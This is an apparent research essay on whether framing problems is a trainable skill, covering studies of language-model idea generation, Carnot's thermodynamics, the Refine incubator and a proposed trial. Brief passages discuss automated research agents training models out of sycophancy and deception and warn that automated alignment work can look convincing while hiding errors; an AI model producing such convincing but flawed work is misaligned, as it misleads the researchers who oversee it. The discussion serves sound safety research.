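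It may be best for the researcher to name the fields herself, choose distant ones, and use a new session for each. In *Assessing the Effect of Cross-Domain Mapping on Creativity in Humans and Large Language Models*, Liu, Dubova and colleagues (2026) asked 140 people and seven models to invent product features, some of them inspired by a random source. Almost any source made people's ideas more original, but the two best models benefited only from the more distant half of the sources. The models were better than people at borrowing how a source works. Asked for a car feature inspired by a pickle, many people suggested green, bumpy paint, while a model suggested tiny capsules of brine that seal scratches.

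For each frame, the model has to give a prediction and something to ignore. Suppose it proposes three frames for sycophancy. The first comes from law and treats the user's stated belief as testimony, so the adviser counts it as evidence. The second comes from anthropology and treats the user as a guest whom the adviser avoids contradicting. The third comes from acoustics and treats the answer as an echo of whatever the adviser last heard. The last three columns show how the adviser's answer should change in three versions of the question.

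| Frame | What to ignore | User believes the wrong answer | Absent stranger believes it | User mentions it but rejects it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testimony | Who is listening | Towards it | Towards it | Away from it |
| Guest | How reliable the belief is | Towards it | No change | Away from it |
| Echo | Who believes what | Towards it | Towards it | Towards it |

The researcher can distinguish these frames using the other two cases, but not the ordinary one. A fourth frame, in which the adviser "mirrors society", would fit any result, so the researcher can discard it without an experiment.

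The researcher prunes the list by hand, merging frames that differ only in wording, dropping those without a real prediction, and checking whether each remaining frame ignores something that matters. This step most needs a person. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that alignment research includes many fuzzy tasks whose results are hard to check, so automated work may look convincing but contain serious errors that nobody notices. Choosing a frame is such a task, and a model that judges its own proposals may repeat the mistake that produced them. Bowkis and colleagues stress that people miss these errors too, so the researcher should rely on experiments like the two above wherever she can. She also has to write the first description, since it determines which puzzle the model works on.

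### Whether the proposals are varied

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models the same 100 open-ended requests, 50 times each, and compared the embeddings of the answers by cosine similarity. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were almost as similar, with averages from 0.71 to 0.82, and two models wrote an identical motto for a self-help page. This suggests that asking a second model often adds little.

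How bad these figures are depends on how high two different ideas score on the same similarity scale. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found that answers to the same request had a median similarity of about 0.7 even when they expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8. The pairs that Jiang and colleagues measured exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the sameness is real. Jiang and colleagues had no human answers to compare with, and Schaeffer and colleagues collected a few but suspected that language models had written most of them. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that new product ideas from separate sessions with a model tend to be less diverse than those from separate people.

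Schaeffer and colleagues also tried rewording the request, for instance by telling the model to write as a poet who avoids clichés. The answers became less similar, but the number of ideas hardly changed. They measured it by the effective number,

*N* = exp(−Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ),

where *p*ᵢ is the share of answers that express idea *i*. It was 3.3 for the plain request and 4.0 for the poet, a difference that could easily be chance. A researcher can use the same formula on her frames. If she collects 20, and 12 are versions of one idea while the other eight are all different, she has the equivalent of about 4.5 equally common frames. She would miss this if she rated them one at a time, a weakness that *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for research, also finds in the usual tests of novelty.

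The evidence closest to framing comes from Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*. They took 11,683 published papers, identified four to eight earlier papers that each built on, and had nine models propose a new idea from the earlier papers' titles and abstracts. They sorted the human and model ideas by the kind of gap each was meant to fill, such as a contradiction, a missing explanation or two unconnected literatures. Connecting literatures accounted for 12% of the human ideas and, depending on the model, 47% to 64% of the model ideas.

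Part of this difference may come from the prompt, which told the models to look for gaps across the papers. The human ideas also came from thousands of teams, and each had already made it to publication. The procedure above has the same weakness as the prompt, because a request for a frame from ecology is a request for a connection. The researcher could use half of her requests to ask for something else, such as which two observations conflict, what nobody has measured, or where the usual explanation should fail.

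### Whether they survive being carried out

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, recruited 43 researchers to carry out research ideas about language models. Each received a randomly assigned idea from either a human expert or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without knowing which, and spent an average of 103 hours on it. Other experts then reviewed the finished projects blind.

Before anyone carried out the ideas, reviewers expected the AI ideas to be more effective, rating them 6.0 out of 10 and the human ideas 4.8. Afterwards the AI ideas scored 4.1, while the human ideas stayed at 4.8. The fall was significantly larger for the AI ideas, but the final difference between the two groups was not significant when each idea counted once. Ratings before and after were mostly weakly related, and the AI ideas that had seemed most exciting tended to score lower for excitement afterwards.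 Pruning should therefore not depend on how good a frame sounds, even to an expert.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, so the result may be weak evidence about current models. Shen and colleagues used newer models, implemented AI-generated solutions to four biomedical problems, and got good results on all four. Four cases are too few to show how often such solutions fail, and the study did not compare them with ideas from human experts. All of these ideas were methods, and a frame may take longer to test because a researcher usually has to turn it into a method or an experiment first.

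### What happens when the help stops

*Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (Kumar, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments using GPT-4o, with 1,100 participants in total. In the first, participants thought of unusual uses for everyday objects such as a tyre or a shoe. Some saw a list of ideas from the model, some saw a list of strategies for finding their own, and the rest had no help. After three rounds and a one-minute computer game, everyone did a final round without help.

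In that round, the people who had seen strategies produced ideas that were less original and more alike than those of people who had never had help. The people who had seen finished ideas showed no significant loss of originality. In the second experiment, participants looked for a word that fits three others, as "book" fits "shelf", "log" and "worm". Participants whom the model had guided towards an answer were later about 11 percentage points less accurate than those without help, with an uncertainty range of 3 to 19 points.

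This is a problem for anyone who wants to use a model as a coach, because a list of frames is more like a list of strategies than a list of answers. But the participants had only two minutes for each object and were not tested again later, so the strategies may have hindered them only because they had not yet learned to use them. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) also found harm in a randomised experiment in which 354 people solved fraction problems. After the experimenters removed the AI assistant without warning, the people who had used it did worse and gave up more readily. Neither study followed researchers over months of work, but both give a researcher who wants to get better at framing another reason to try it herself before asking a model.

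### A comparison with 28 researchers

The strongest recent result in favour of machine-generated ideas concerns failures that researchers can already measure. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to train small models out of ten problems, including sycophancy and deception. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour, saw the score and tried again. The score was based on the share of the distance to a perfect result that the method covered:

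share closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score).

If a method raises a model's score from 0.5 to 0.9 on a test where 1 is perfect, it has closed 80% of the gap. Methods that damaged the model's general abilities didn't count.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety proposed 30 ideas for seven of the problems, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems, after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average, while six researchers' ideas closed an average of 20%. The best human idea did much better than that average. Anthropic, which makes Claude and hosted the experiment, puts the agents' lead over that idea at 20%.

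Anthropic cautions that this is not a direct comparison, because the researchers could not revise their ideas. This matters a lot because, for three of the seven problems, no human idea both scored above zero and left the model's general abilities intact. A researcher whose method closed most of the gap but made the model worse at arithmetic could not try training it more gently, while the agents had about 150 tries. Chen, Wen and Kirchner add that choosing the best of so many noisy scores overstates the agents' results. If 150 equally good methods had scores that varied by chance with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best would look about 8 points better than it was.

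Still, the gains appear to be real. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on larger models, and they mostly held up in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

The tests already contained a frame, so these results are not yet evidence that the agents can find a new one. The tests specified what counts as sycophancy, which questions to ask the model, how to score its answers and what to ignore. The agents only had to find a better method within that frame. On sycophancy, 98% of their proposals trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, a technique that builds on published work. The scores kept rising even though the proposals did not become more varied over time, so variety hardly mattered for this task. But a researcher without the right frame has no score she can use to check whether she is getting closer to it.

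She also couldn't learn from a higher score which of the three frames for sycophancy is right, because training a model to contradict mistaken users could raise the score whether the model had been weighing testimony, humouring a guest or repeating an echo. To find out, she would need a different test, with questions about both the absent stranger and the wrong answer that the user rejects. An agent that proposed such a test, and showed that the old one had mixed up two problems, would have done something much closer to framing. The 28 researchers had no chance to do this either, since the experiment scored them on the same tests.

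Chen, Wen and Kirchner acknowledge this limit for failures that are new or rare. "Without benchmarks, AARs [the agents] have nothing to hill-climb against," they write. Their report's title is also narrower than the original, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, which lacked the word "well-characterized".

### Whether human practice still pays

One position is that people should spend their time on something other than practising coming up with ideas. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave agents the problem of training a strong model with only a weaker one to supervise it. The agents outperformed human researchers, and Wen and colleagues conclude that automating this kind of research is "already practical". Chen, Wen and Kirchner also started 30 runs from a human idea and 30 without one, and found that the human ideas made no difference.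 If models can already pick a good direction and borrow structure from distant fields better than most people, spending an hour inventing examples of equilibria looks like a waste of time.

The opposing position is based on tasks that have no score. Someone has to notice when a test measures the wrong thing, or when twelve of twenty proposals are the same idea, and a person who has never worked with frames may be bad at both. The experiments on assistance also suggest that people who let a model do this thinking may get worse at it. Human direction was of no use in a task where the benchmark had already set the direction, but that result is weak evidence about tasks where nobody has set one.

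The second position seems stronger for now, though it rests on the untested assumption that practice with frames makes people better at rejecting bad ones. It also favors exercises that train people to reject bad frames, such as builder/breaker and the prompt "I would drop this frame if I saw …", over the Framing Practicum, which mostly trains them to come up with examples, a task a model can do in seconds.

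## Whether framing is a skill or a description after the fact

Sceptics suspect that people mostly attach frames to thinking they have already finished, in which case an exercise has little to train. People who praise a frame already know how the problem turned out. Shannon's frame looks natural because telephone engineers went on to use it, and an untidy flat looks like an equilibrium to someone who has watched the mess come back. Sceptics also argue that a frame can easily be made to fit.

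### "You could think of it as"

DirectedEvolution turned lunch into a stable equilibrium by choosing what to count as part of the system. The same method works on a bank account. Suppose a woman's current account usually holds about €2,000. She receives a €500 bonus, and a month later the balance is back at €2,000, which looks like an equilibrium. But she has moved the €500 into savings, so the total across both accounts has not fallen. If she decides which accounts to count after seeing both balances, she can choose whether to find an equilibrium.

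Said Achmiz, a persistent critic of frames on LessWrong, calls framing the "you could think of it as" approach. He says that even if you could think of something that way, you could just as easily not. He asks whether the description helps anyone make unusually accurate predictions or explain things more briefly, or whether it leads them into false analogies. He also thinks that people who enjoy LessWrong invent abstractions by instinct, so many of them will be superfluous. One of his opponents conceded the danger, using the example of calling an elephant a huge human whose only hand is a tentacle. The description gets something right, but someone who has never seen an elephant can't tell what.

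Achmiz also complained, more specifically, that Wentworth had given no example of two competing frames that were both correct, or of a person who set out to create a useful frame and succeeded. Arnold accepted the criticism in his review of *Shared Frames Are Capital Investments in Coordination*, but has yet to answer it. He wants frame design to become a branch of engineering, and he thinks examples as thorough as Achmiz demands would both persuade sceptics and help designers. He had listed plenty of frames in his own posts, but hadn't chosen them for that purpose.

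Mechanics can supply the first kind of example. A bead slides without friction down a wire from a height of 5 metres. Someone who thinks about energy gets its final speed in one line,

*v* = √(2*gh*) ≈ 9.9 metres per second,

and can ignore the shape of the wire. Someone who wants to know how long the bead takes has to think about forces, and then the shape matters. On a straight wire the answer is 2.0 seconds at 30 degrees and 1.2 seconds at 60. Both frames are correct, but they make different questions easy. Achmiz could say that these are simply two sets of truths about one bead, and he would be right, but an engineer still has to decide which set to start from.

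As for the boundary, the remedy is to fix it before looking. The woman with the bank account could say in advance that her current account alone will be within €100 of €2,000 by the end of next month. How far a correct prediction supports the frame depends on the ratio

*P*(result | frame is right) / *P*(result | frame is wrong).

If she would see that balance 90% of the time with an equilibrium and 30% of the time without one, the likelihood ratio is 3, which is modest support. If she chooses the boundary afterwards, she will find something that fits about equally often in either case, so the ratio is close to 1 and she has learned almost nothing. The practicum never requires participants to commit themselves in advance. The objection therefore applies to many of the answers on the forum, but not to frames in general.

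### Carnot and his father

A second doubt is that researchers may work on a problem for years, solve it, and only then describe the frame they supposedly used. The history of science should help here, since it sometimes shows whether the frame or the solution came first. The founding of thermodynamics is a good case to examine because historians know a good deal about where its main ideas came from.

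In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot published a short book on the power of heat engines. He wanted to know how much work an engine can get out of a given quantity of heat, and whether alcohol or mercury vapour would do better than steam. He concluded that the limit depends only on the temperature at which the engine takes in heat and the temperature at which it discharges it. In modern terms, the largest share of the heat that an engine can turn into work is

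1 − *T*(cold) / *T*(hot),

with both temperatures measured from absolute zero. A boiler at 150°C and a condenser at 30°C give 28%, whatever the fluid. Engineers can therefore ignore the fluid and the layout of the engine, and ask where heat passes from hot to cold without doing any work. That is a frame in Wentworth's full sense.

Carnot's argument relies on an ideal engine that can also run backwards. Suppose this engine gets 28 units of work as 100 units of heat pass through it, and somebody claims to have a better one that gets 30 from the same heat. Then 28 of those 30 units can drive the ideal engine in reverse, which returns all the heat to the boiler. (Carnot, like many of his contemporaries, believed that heat was a fluid that engines do not use up.) Everything is now back where it started, except that 2 units of work have come from nowhere. That would be perpetual motion, which is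 impossible, so the better engine cannot exist.

Norton (2022), in *How Analogy Helped Create the New Science of Thermodynamics*, traces Sadi Carnot's central idea to his father, Lazare. In a 1783 essay on machines in general, from levers to pumps, Lazare argued that all machines waste power through shocks when hard parts collide, and that the most efficient ones move without shocks. Such movements can run equally well in either direction. Sadi replaced collisions with jumps in temperature. Losses from these jumps are harder to notice, because colliding parts make noise and heat crossing a temperature gap does not. Norton thinks this step would have been hard to take without Lazare's work.

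If Norton is right, much of this frame existed 41 years before the son used it, and he recognised his father's pattern in a new kind of machine and then altered it. He was deliberately looking for a general theory. He wrote in his book that machines driven by water, wind or muscle already have a complete theory, and that heat engines need a similar one. This partly provides the other example Achmiz wanted, of somebody creating a useful frame on purpose. As the sceptics would expect, others named it later, and the word "thermo-dynamic" dates only from 1852.

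Müller's *What Carnot's Father Taught His Son About Thermodynamics* stresses the waterwheel, a common engine that Lazare Carnot had also described. Builders of steam engines still had no theory and worked by trial and error, and the son's book begins by comparing steam engines to waterwheels. Someone used to waterwheels would naturally look at how far the water falls, and then at how far the heat falls.

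The analogy also fails at an important point. A wheel can turn smoothly without shocks because moving things keep moving, but heat stops flowing once temperatures are equal, so an engine with no temperature differences would stand still. Carnot's ideal process has to be in balance and under way at the same time, which is a contradiction if taken literally and has confused students ever since. A strict reviewer of candidate frames might well have rejected the analogy.

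Sceptics can fairly reply that Norton's account is a description after the fact. Sadi Carnot did not cite his father's essay as the source of his idea. The two lived mostly apart, and historians know of only one visit, lasting a few weeks in 1821, when they might have discussed heat engines. Two earlier historians filled eight tables with similarities between the father's work and the son's, but Norton considers many of them insignificant. His best evidence is that other people were writing about steam engines at the time, and none came close to a theory as general as Sadi's. Still, he calls it unanswerable whether Sadi would have managed without his father's example.

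Norton's work on Einstein gives the sceptics a better case. By his reconstruction, Einstein came to the idea that observers in motion can disagree about which events are simultaneous only after years of exploration had left no other workable option. He probably would not have found this frame by spending an afternoon listing candidates.

### Skill or luck

Adam Shimi studied the Carnot story while training himself to clear up confused problems, hoping to find mental moves that other people could copy. A commenter suggested that Carnot may just have been lucky, one of about a thousand people who tried theories that each had a one in a thousand chance of success. If so, studying Carnot would teach you no more than studying the people who failed, and possibly less.

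Shimi answered that an idea drawn at random from everything imaginable would have practically no chance, so something must have guided Carnot. He also pointed out that nobody rediscovered the result in the next 25 years. The commenter agreed that intuition rules out most of the nonsense, but thought it did so for the thousand as well. And the long silence proves little. If ten such theories appeared each year, the chance that none of them succeeded in 25 years would be

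0.999²⁵⁰ ≈ 78%.

If Carnot alone had the right guide, the silence would have been nearly certain. The evidence therefore favours Shimi's view by a factor of less than 1.3, which is very little.

The commenter seems right that studying only successes can't settle this. A historian would have to collect the other analogies people tried on the steam engine, including the bad ones, and check whether those borrowed from a working theory of something else did better than the rest. The same applies to Wentworth's use of Shannon. The Carnot case shows that a frame can come before a solution, but it provides little evidence of how often this happens.

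### Knowing a lot of mathematics

Another rival explanation is that people who are good at finding frames know more than others. Some of Wentworth's advice supports this. For people who want to specialise in problems that nobody understands, he recommends studying subjects that are useful in many fields, such as probability, information theory, control theory, microeconomics and linear algebra. He also suggests keeping ten or twenty unsolved problems in mind and trying each new technique on them. His own list once included fusion power, ageing, beating the stock market and building a flying broomstick.

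His example is a card game called Proset. Each card has dots of various colours, and the player looks for a group of cards on which every colour appears an even number of times. Suppose one card has red and green dots, another green and blue, and another red and blue. Each colour appears twice, so the three cards are a solution.

Trying every group is impractical with many cards, since 61 cards form about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ groups. But a player can write each card as a column of ones and zeros, with one row for each colour, and treat two as equal to zero. This turns the game into a standard linear algebra exercise that a computer can solve in a few hundred thousand steps. For someone who has studied linear algebra, the only hard part is recognizing that it applies.

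This supports both sides. Seeing it required knowing the mathematics, but many people who know the mathematics would still miss it. Wentworth concludes that people can postpone learning to use a technique until they need it, but not learning to recognise where it applies, because otherwise they won't know that they need it.

A rough model shows why it is hard to separate knowledge from skill. Let *c* be the share of useful framing tools that a person knows, and *r* the chance that she thinks of the right one if she knows it. Her chance of success is then

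*P* = *c* × *r*.

If she knows 40% of the tools and, when she knows the right one, thinks of it 30% of the time, she succeeds 12% of the time. Doubling either figure raises her success rate to 24%, so an observer who sees only her successes can't tell which has improved. The laboratory results show that knowing a tool and thinking to use it are separate, since students who remembered the general's story often failed to think of using it. But a year of courses is likely to improve both, while a half-hour exercise on a familiar concept can improve only recognition (*r*).

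Wentworth says that, apart from university coursework, he has never made much use of exercises or flashcards. He modeled his suggestions on what he had done while working on hard problems, and he thinks they would probably build the same abilities faster. He may be right, but his own ability is evidence that years of work on hard problems can build these skills, and he has no comparable evidence for the exercises.

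### Formulating the problem

Shimi liked Wentworth's advice but thought it neglected the separate skill of formulating a good problem. Finding a fast way to play Proset is a well-defined task, but the pioneers of computer science faced questions like "what is a computation?" Recognising a technique doesn't help much when nobody has said what it should achieve. Shimi suspected that people have many more general methods for simplifying a clear problem than for turning a confused one into a clear one.

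Wentworth disagreed, at least about problems where current methods fail. He cited P versus NP, the question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Mathematicians have stated it precisely and produced related questions that look simpler. Wentworth thought these questions were no easier, because they keep everything that made the original hard. In his view, finding a part that is truly easier takes the same sort of fuzzy thinking as defining computation did.

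He also described how he gets from an intuition to mathematics. He plays with examples, sees where proofs fail, looks for similar systems elsewhere, and then states the intuition exactly, without adding assumptions. Suppose a researcher feels that an AI becomes harder to oversee as it becomes more capable. She can write that difficulty rises with capability. If she writes that difficulty equals capability squared, she also claims that doubling capability quadruples difficulty, which was not part of her intuition.

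This is sensible advice, and it makes formulation seem more teachable. But both were arguing from experience, and neither gave an example of teaching it successfully. Shimi's distinction also matters for the Framing Practicum even if Wentworth is right about the underlying skill, because participants always start from a definition, illustrated with a marble, rather than from a muddle.

### Refine

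In 2022 Shimi tried to produce new approaches on demand by running Refine, a three-month incubator at Conjecture, an alignment company in London. Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022) explains the reasoning. No existing approach seemed likely to solve alignment by itself, so the field needed many more people working on the problem from different angles. But newcomers usually learned from established researchers and absorbed their assumptions, and those who worked alone got almost no feedback.

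Shimi's first criterion for selecting people was that they be "relentlessly resourceful", the investor Paul Graham's phrase for people who keep trying new things until something works. The second was access to unusual ideas and frames, and the third was an understanding of alignment. The first cohort had five members, none of them British or American: Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, Chin Ze Shen, Tamsin Leake, Linda Linsefors and Paul Bricman. Two already knew the field well, two had thought about it a good deal on their own, and one was fairly new to it.

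Participants began with two weeks on the history and philosophy of science and on how alignment researchers gain knowledge. For the next ten weeks, they repeated a cycle in which each participant proposed an idea, then discussed its assumptions, its failings, and what was interesting about how it failed. If the discussion left something to pursue, the next cycle started from there. Otherwise, the participant wrote up the idea and began another. Shimi acted as a generalist mentor because he wanted someone who could criticise almost any approach without steering participants towards the mentor's own.

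The programme was a serious attempt to make room for new frames, but before it started, participants read five well-known researchers' views of alignment, including Wentworth's. This gave them a common background and may also have narrowed the range of frames they later proposed.

Participants published about 25 posts. *Refine* (Bloom, 2022), the Alignment Forum's index page for the programme, lists several of them. Chin Ze Shen asked what would happen if researchers treated AI safety like a technical safety problem in engineering, which is a clear example of borrowing a frame. Bricman wrote about tying an AI's internal representations to human ones, and about testing alignment proposals against a set of risk scenarios.

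In *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022), Shimi scored the programme 0 out of 5 on its goal of producing researchers with radically different agendas of their own. Two participants were pursuing their own ideas, but these weren't radically different from established ones. A third was still building an agenda, a fourth had found neglected work in growing the field, and the fifth felt they needed more training first. All five said they would highly recommend the programme and that it had been more useful than whatever they would otherwise have done. Several alignment researchers thought the participants had come to understand the problem deeply, though others were more negative.

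Shimi blamed the design more than the participants. He had advertised mainly on websites and chat groups for rationalists and effective altruists, which were never going to attract a linguist or a sociologist. Each participant also lacked at least one trait that independent research requires, such as the ability to generate ideas or to tolerate the work's emotional and material strains. He would also have used more explicit exercises, with a quick tour of the field and an early effort to find flaws in people's models of alignment. That approach is closer to builder/breaker than to the free exploration he had offered.

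A score of 0 out of 5 counts against only the most optimistic expectations. If each participant has a chance *p* of arriving at a radically new agenda, the chance that none of five does is (1 − *p*)⁵. That is about a third if *p* is 20%, which would be remarkably high, and 59% if *p* is 10%. Another commenter on the programme thought Shimi's standard too harsh, and expected success to usually mean variations on existing approaches, even when everything goes well. A fairer measure might be whether established researchers think a participant is on the way to something promising.

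Three months is also very short. Leake later founded an organisation for research on the theory of agents. In *Orthogonal*, she says it has its own research agenda but largely shares MIRI's picture of the risk from AI, so it seems to be a new group taking a familiar approach.

Without a comparison group, nobody can say what these five people would have done anyway. Shimi came to doubt the goal of creating researchers who would create new directions, because he decided it left the hard question of what would solve alignment to somebody else. He planned no second cohort and returned to studying that question himself.

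### What came after

Refine has no obvious direct successor. Shimi hoped two other programmes would cover most of what it had offered. MATS, which places newcomers with established mentors, seemed open to some of his ideas. A participant in its first run, in 2021–22, remembered it as more open-ended than the apprenticeship it later became. PIBBSS, which brings in people from other disciplines, came closer to Refine's aim of variety, but Shimi noted that, like Refine, it had trouble reaching the fields furthest from alignment, such as the social sciences.

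A newer organisation seeks variety in a different way. *Resolution (fka Sequent)* announces a large non-profit, with researchers from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team among its staff, that will pursue several theoretical and experimental bets at once. Its founders accept that all of them could fail. They are investing heavily in automation and expect theory to help them decide which automated research is worth following, on the grounds that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments". Resolution does research rather than teaching framing, so its results won't show whether anyone can learn the skill. But its founders have focused on judging candidates, whereas Refine focused mostly on generating them.

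### Turning hindsight into practice

If people see the right frame only afterwards, they can still try to learn from the delay. Arnold has an exercise for this called "Think It Faster". Someone who has just solved a problem asks what would have led her to the answer sooner, then tries to turn her reply into something she can do next time.

In the experiments of Rao and colleagues, the model's apparent resistance to bad advice turned out to depend on the length of the good answers. A researcher in their position could write down the steps she took, then the shortest route she can now imagine to that result. On that route, she would have compared the two sets of answers on simple features such as length and format before training anything.

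The lesson then has to be specific enough to act on and general enough to cover hidden differences other than this one. "When two datasets are supposed to differ in one respect, spend ten minutes listing other ways they might differ" gives her a trigger and an action. "Check the length of the answers" is too narrow, because the next hidden difference will be something else, and "Be more careful" is too broad to act on.

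The obvious weakness is that a short route to any solution is easy to see in hindsight. Someone could say now that Carnot's rivals should have read his father's essay, but they had no reason to choose it at the time. So the cue has to be something a researcher could have noticed while working on the problem. She should also count how many of her last ten problems had the cue. If eight had it and it would have helped in one, following it every time may take more time than it saves.

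She then needs to test the rule on new problems. Suppose she writes it on a card and records, for her next ten comparisons of datasets, whether it helped her find a difference that mattered. The rule began as an account of her past work, but now it makes a prediction that can fail. This makes the exercise a better answer to the sceptics than the practicum is, although nobody seems to have measured whether people who do it solve their next problem any faster.

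### A trial that could settle it

Researchers could test much of this dispute by extending the trial proposed for testing transfer, which compares people who do a practicum with people who read about the same frames. They would give volunteers a short quiz on the relevant mathematics and science, then pair people with similar scores. A coin toss would assign one of each pair to the practica, perhaps four half-hour sessions, and the other to two hours of reading.

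As before, a different person would send the volunteers unfamiliar problems a month later, with no mention of frames. Volunteers would have agreed at the start to take part in later studies without being told how the studies were connected. For each problem, they would write what they would want to find out first, what they would ignore, and what they expected to happen. Judges who did not know which group an answer came from would then decide whether it used a fitting frame, working from a list drawn up before the trial began. A volunteer who asked what would move the resting point would be using the equilibrium frame, even without using the word "equilibrium".

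Suppose 20% of the readers use a fitting frame unprompted, and the organisers want to be able to detect a rise to 40%, a smaller gain than the earlier example assumed. The usual formula for the number of people in each group is

*n* = [1.96√(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates and *p̄* is their average. This gives about 82 people a group. If the practica really have that effect, a trial of this size will detect it four times out of five. If they have none, it will report a difference by chance one time in twenty. The estimate would still be rough. An observed gain of exactly 20 percentage points would be compatible with a true gain of anything from about 6 to 34.

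The formula assumes one problem per person. Giving each person several problems would reduce the number of people needed, though not in proportion, because someone who does well on one problem will tend to do well on the others. With *m* problems each and a correlation of ρ between a person's results, the number of people is multiplied by (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)/*m*. Four problems and a correlation of 0.3 would reduce it from 82 to about 39. But volunteers might guess the purpose after the first problem or two, so it would be safer to recruit the full number and treat the first problem as the main result.

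Problems that only appear to fit a frame would test Achmiz's objection. If people who did the practica used more frames on those problems too, they would have learned to see equilibria where there are none. The quiz would address the argument about breadth. If quiz scores predicted success and the practica added nothing, ambitious theorists would do better to take another mathematics course. If the practica helped among people with equal scores, knowledge alone could not easily explain the gain, because both groups would have read about or practised the same frames.

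An hour of puzzles can't show whether important frames emerge only from years of work. To test that, researchers could keep dated notes on each frame they try on their main problem, with a prediction and a sentence on what the frame lets them ignore. When someone makes progress, others could check whether the successful frame was already in the notes and how many failed frames were recorded alongside it, which historians can't do for Carnot because they lack such a record.

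The trial would be cheap. Paying 164 people $30 an hour for three hours would cost just under $15,000, about a third of what Refine planned to spend on stipends for five people.
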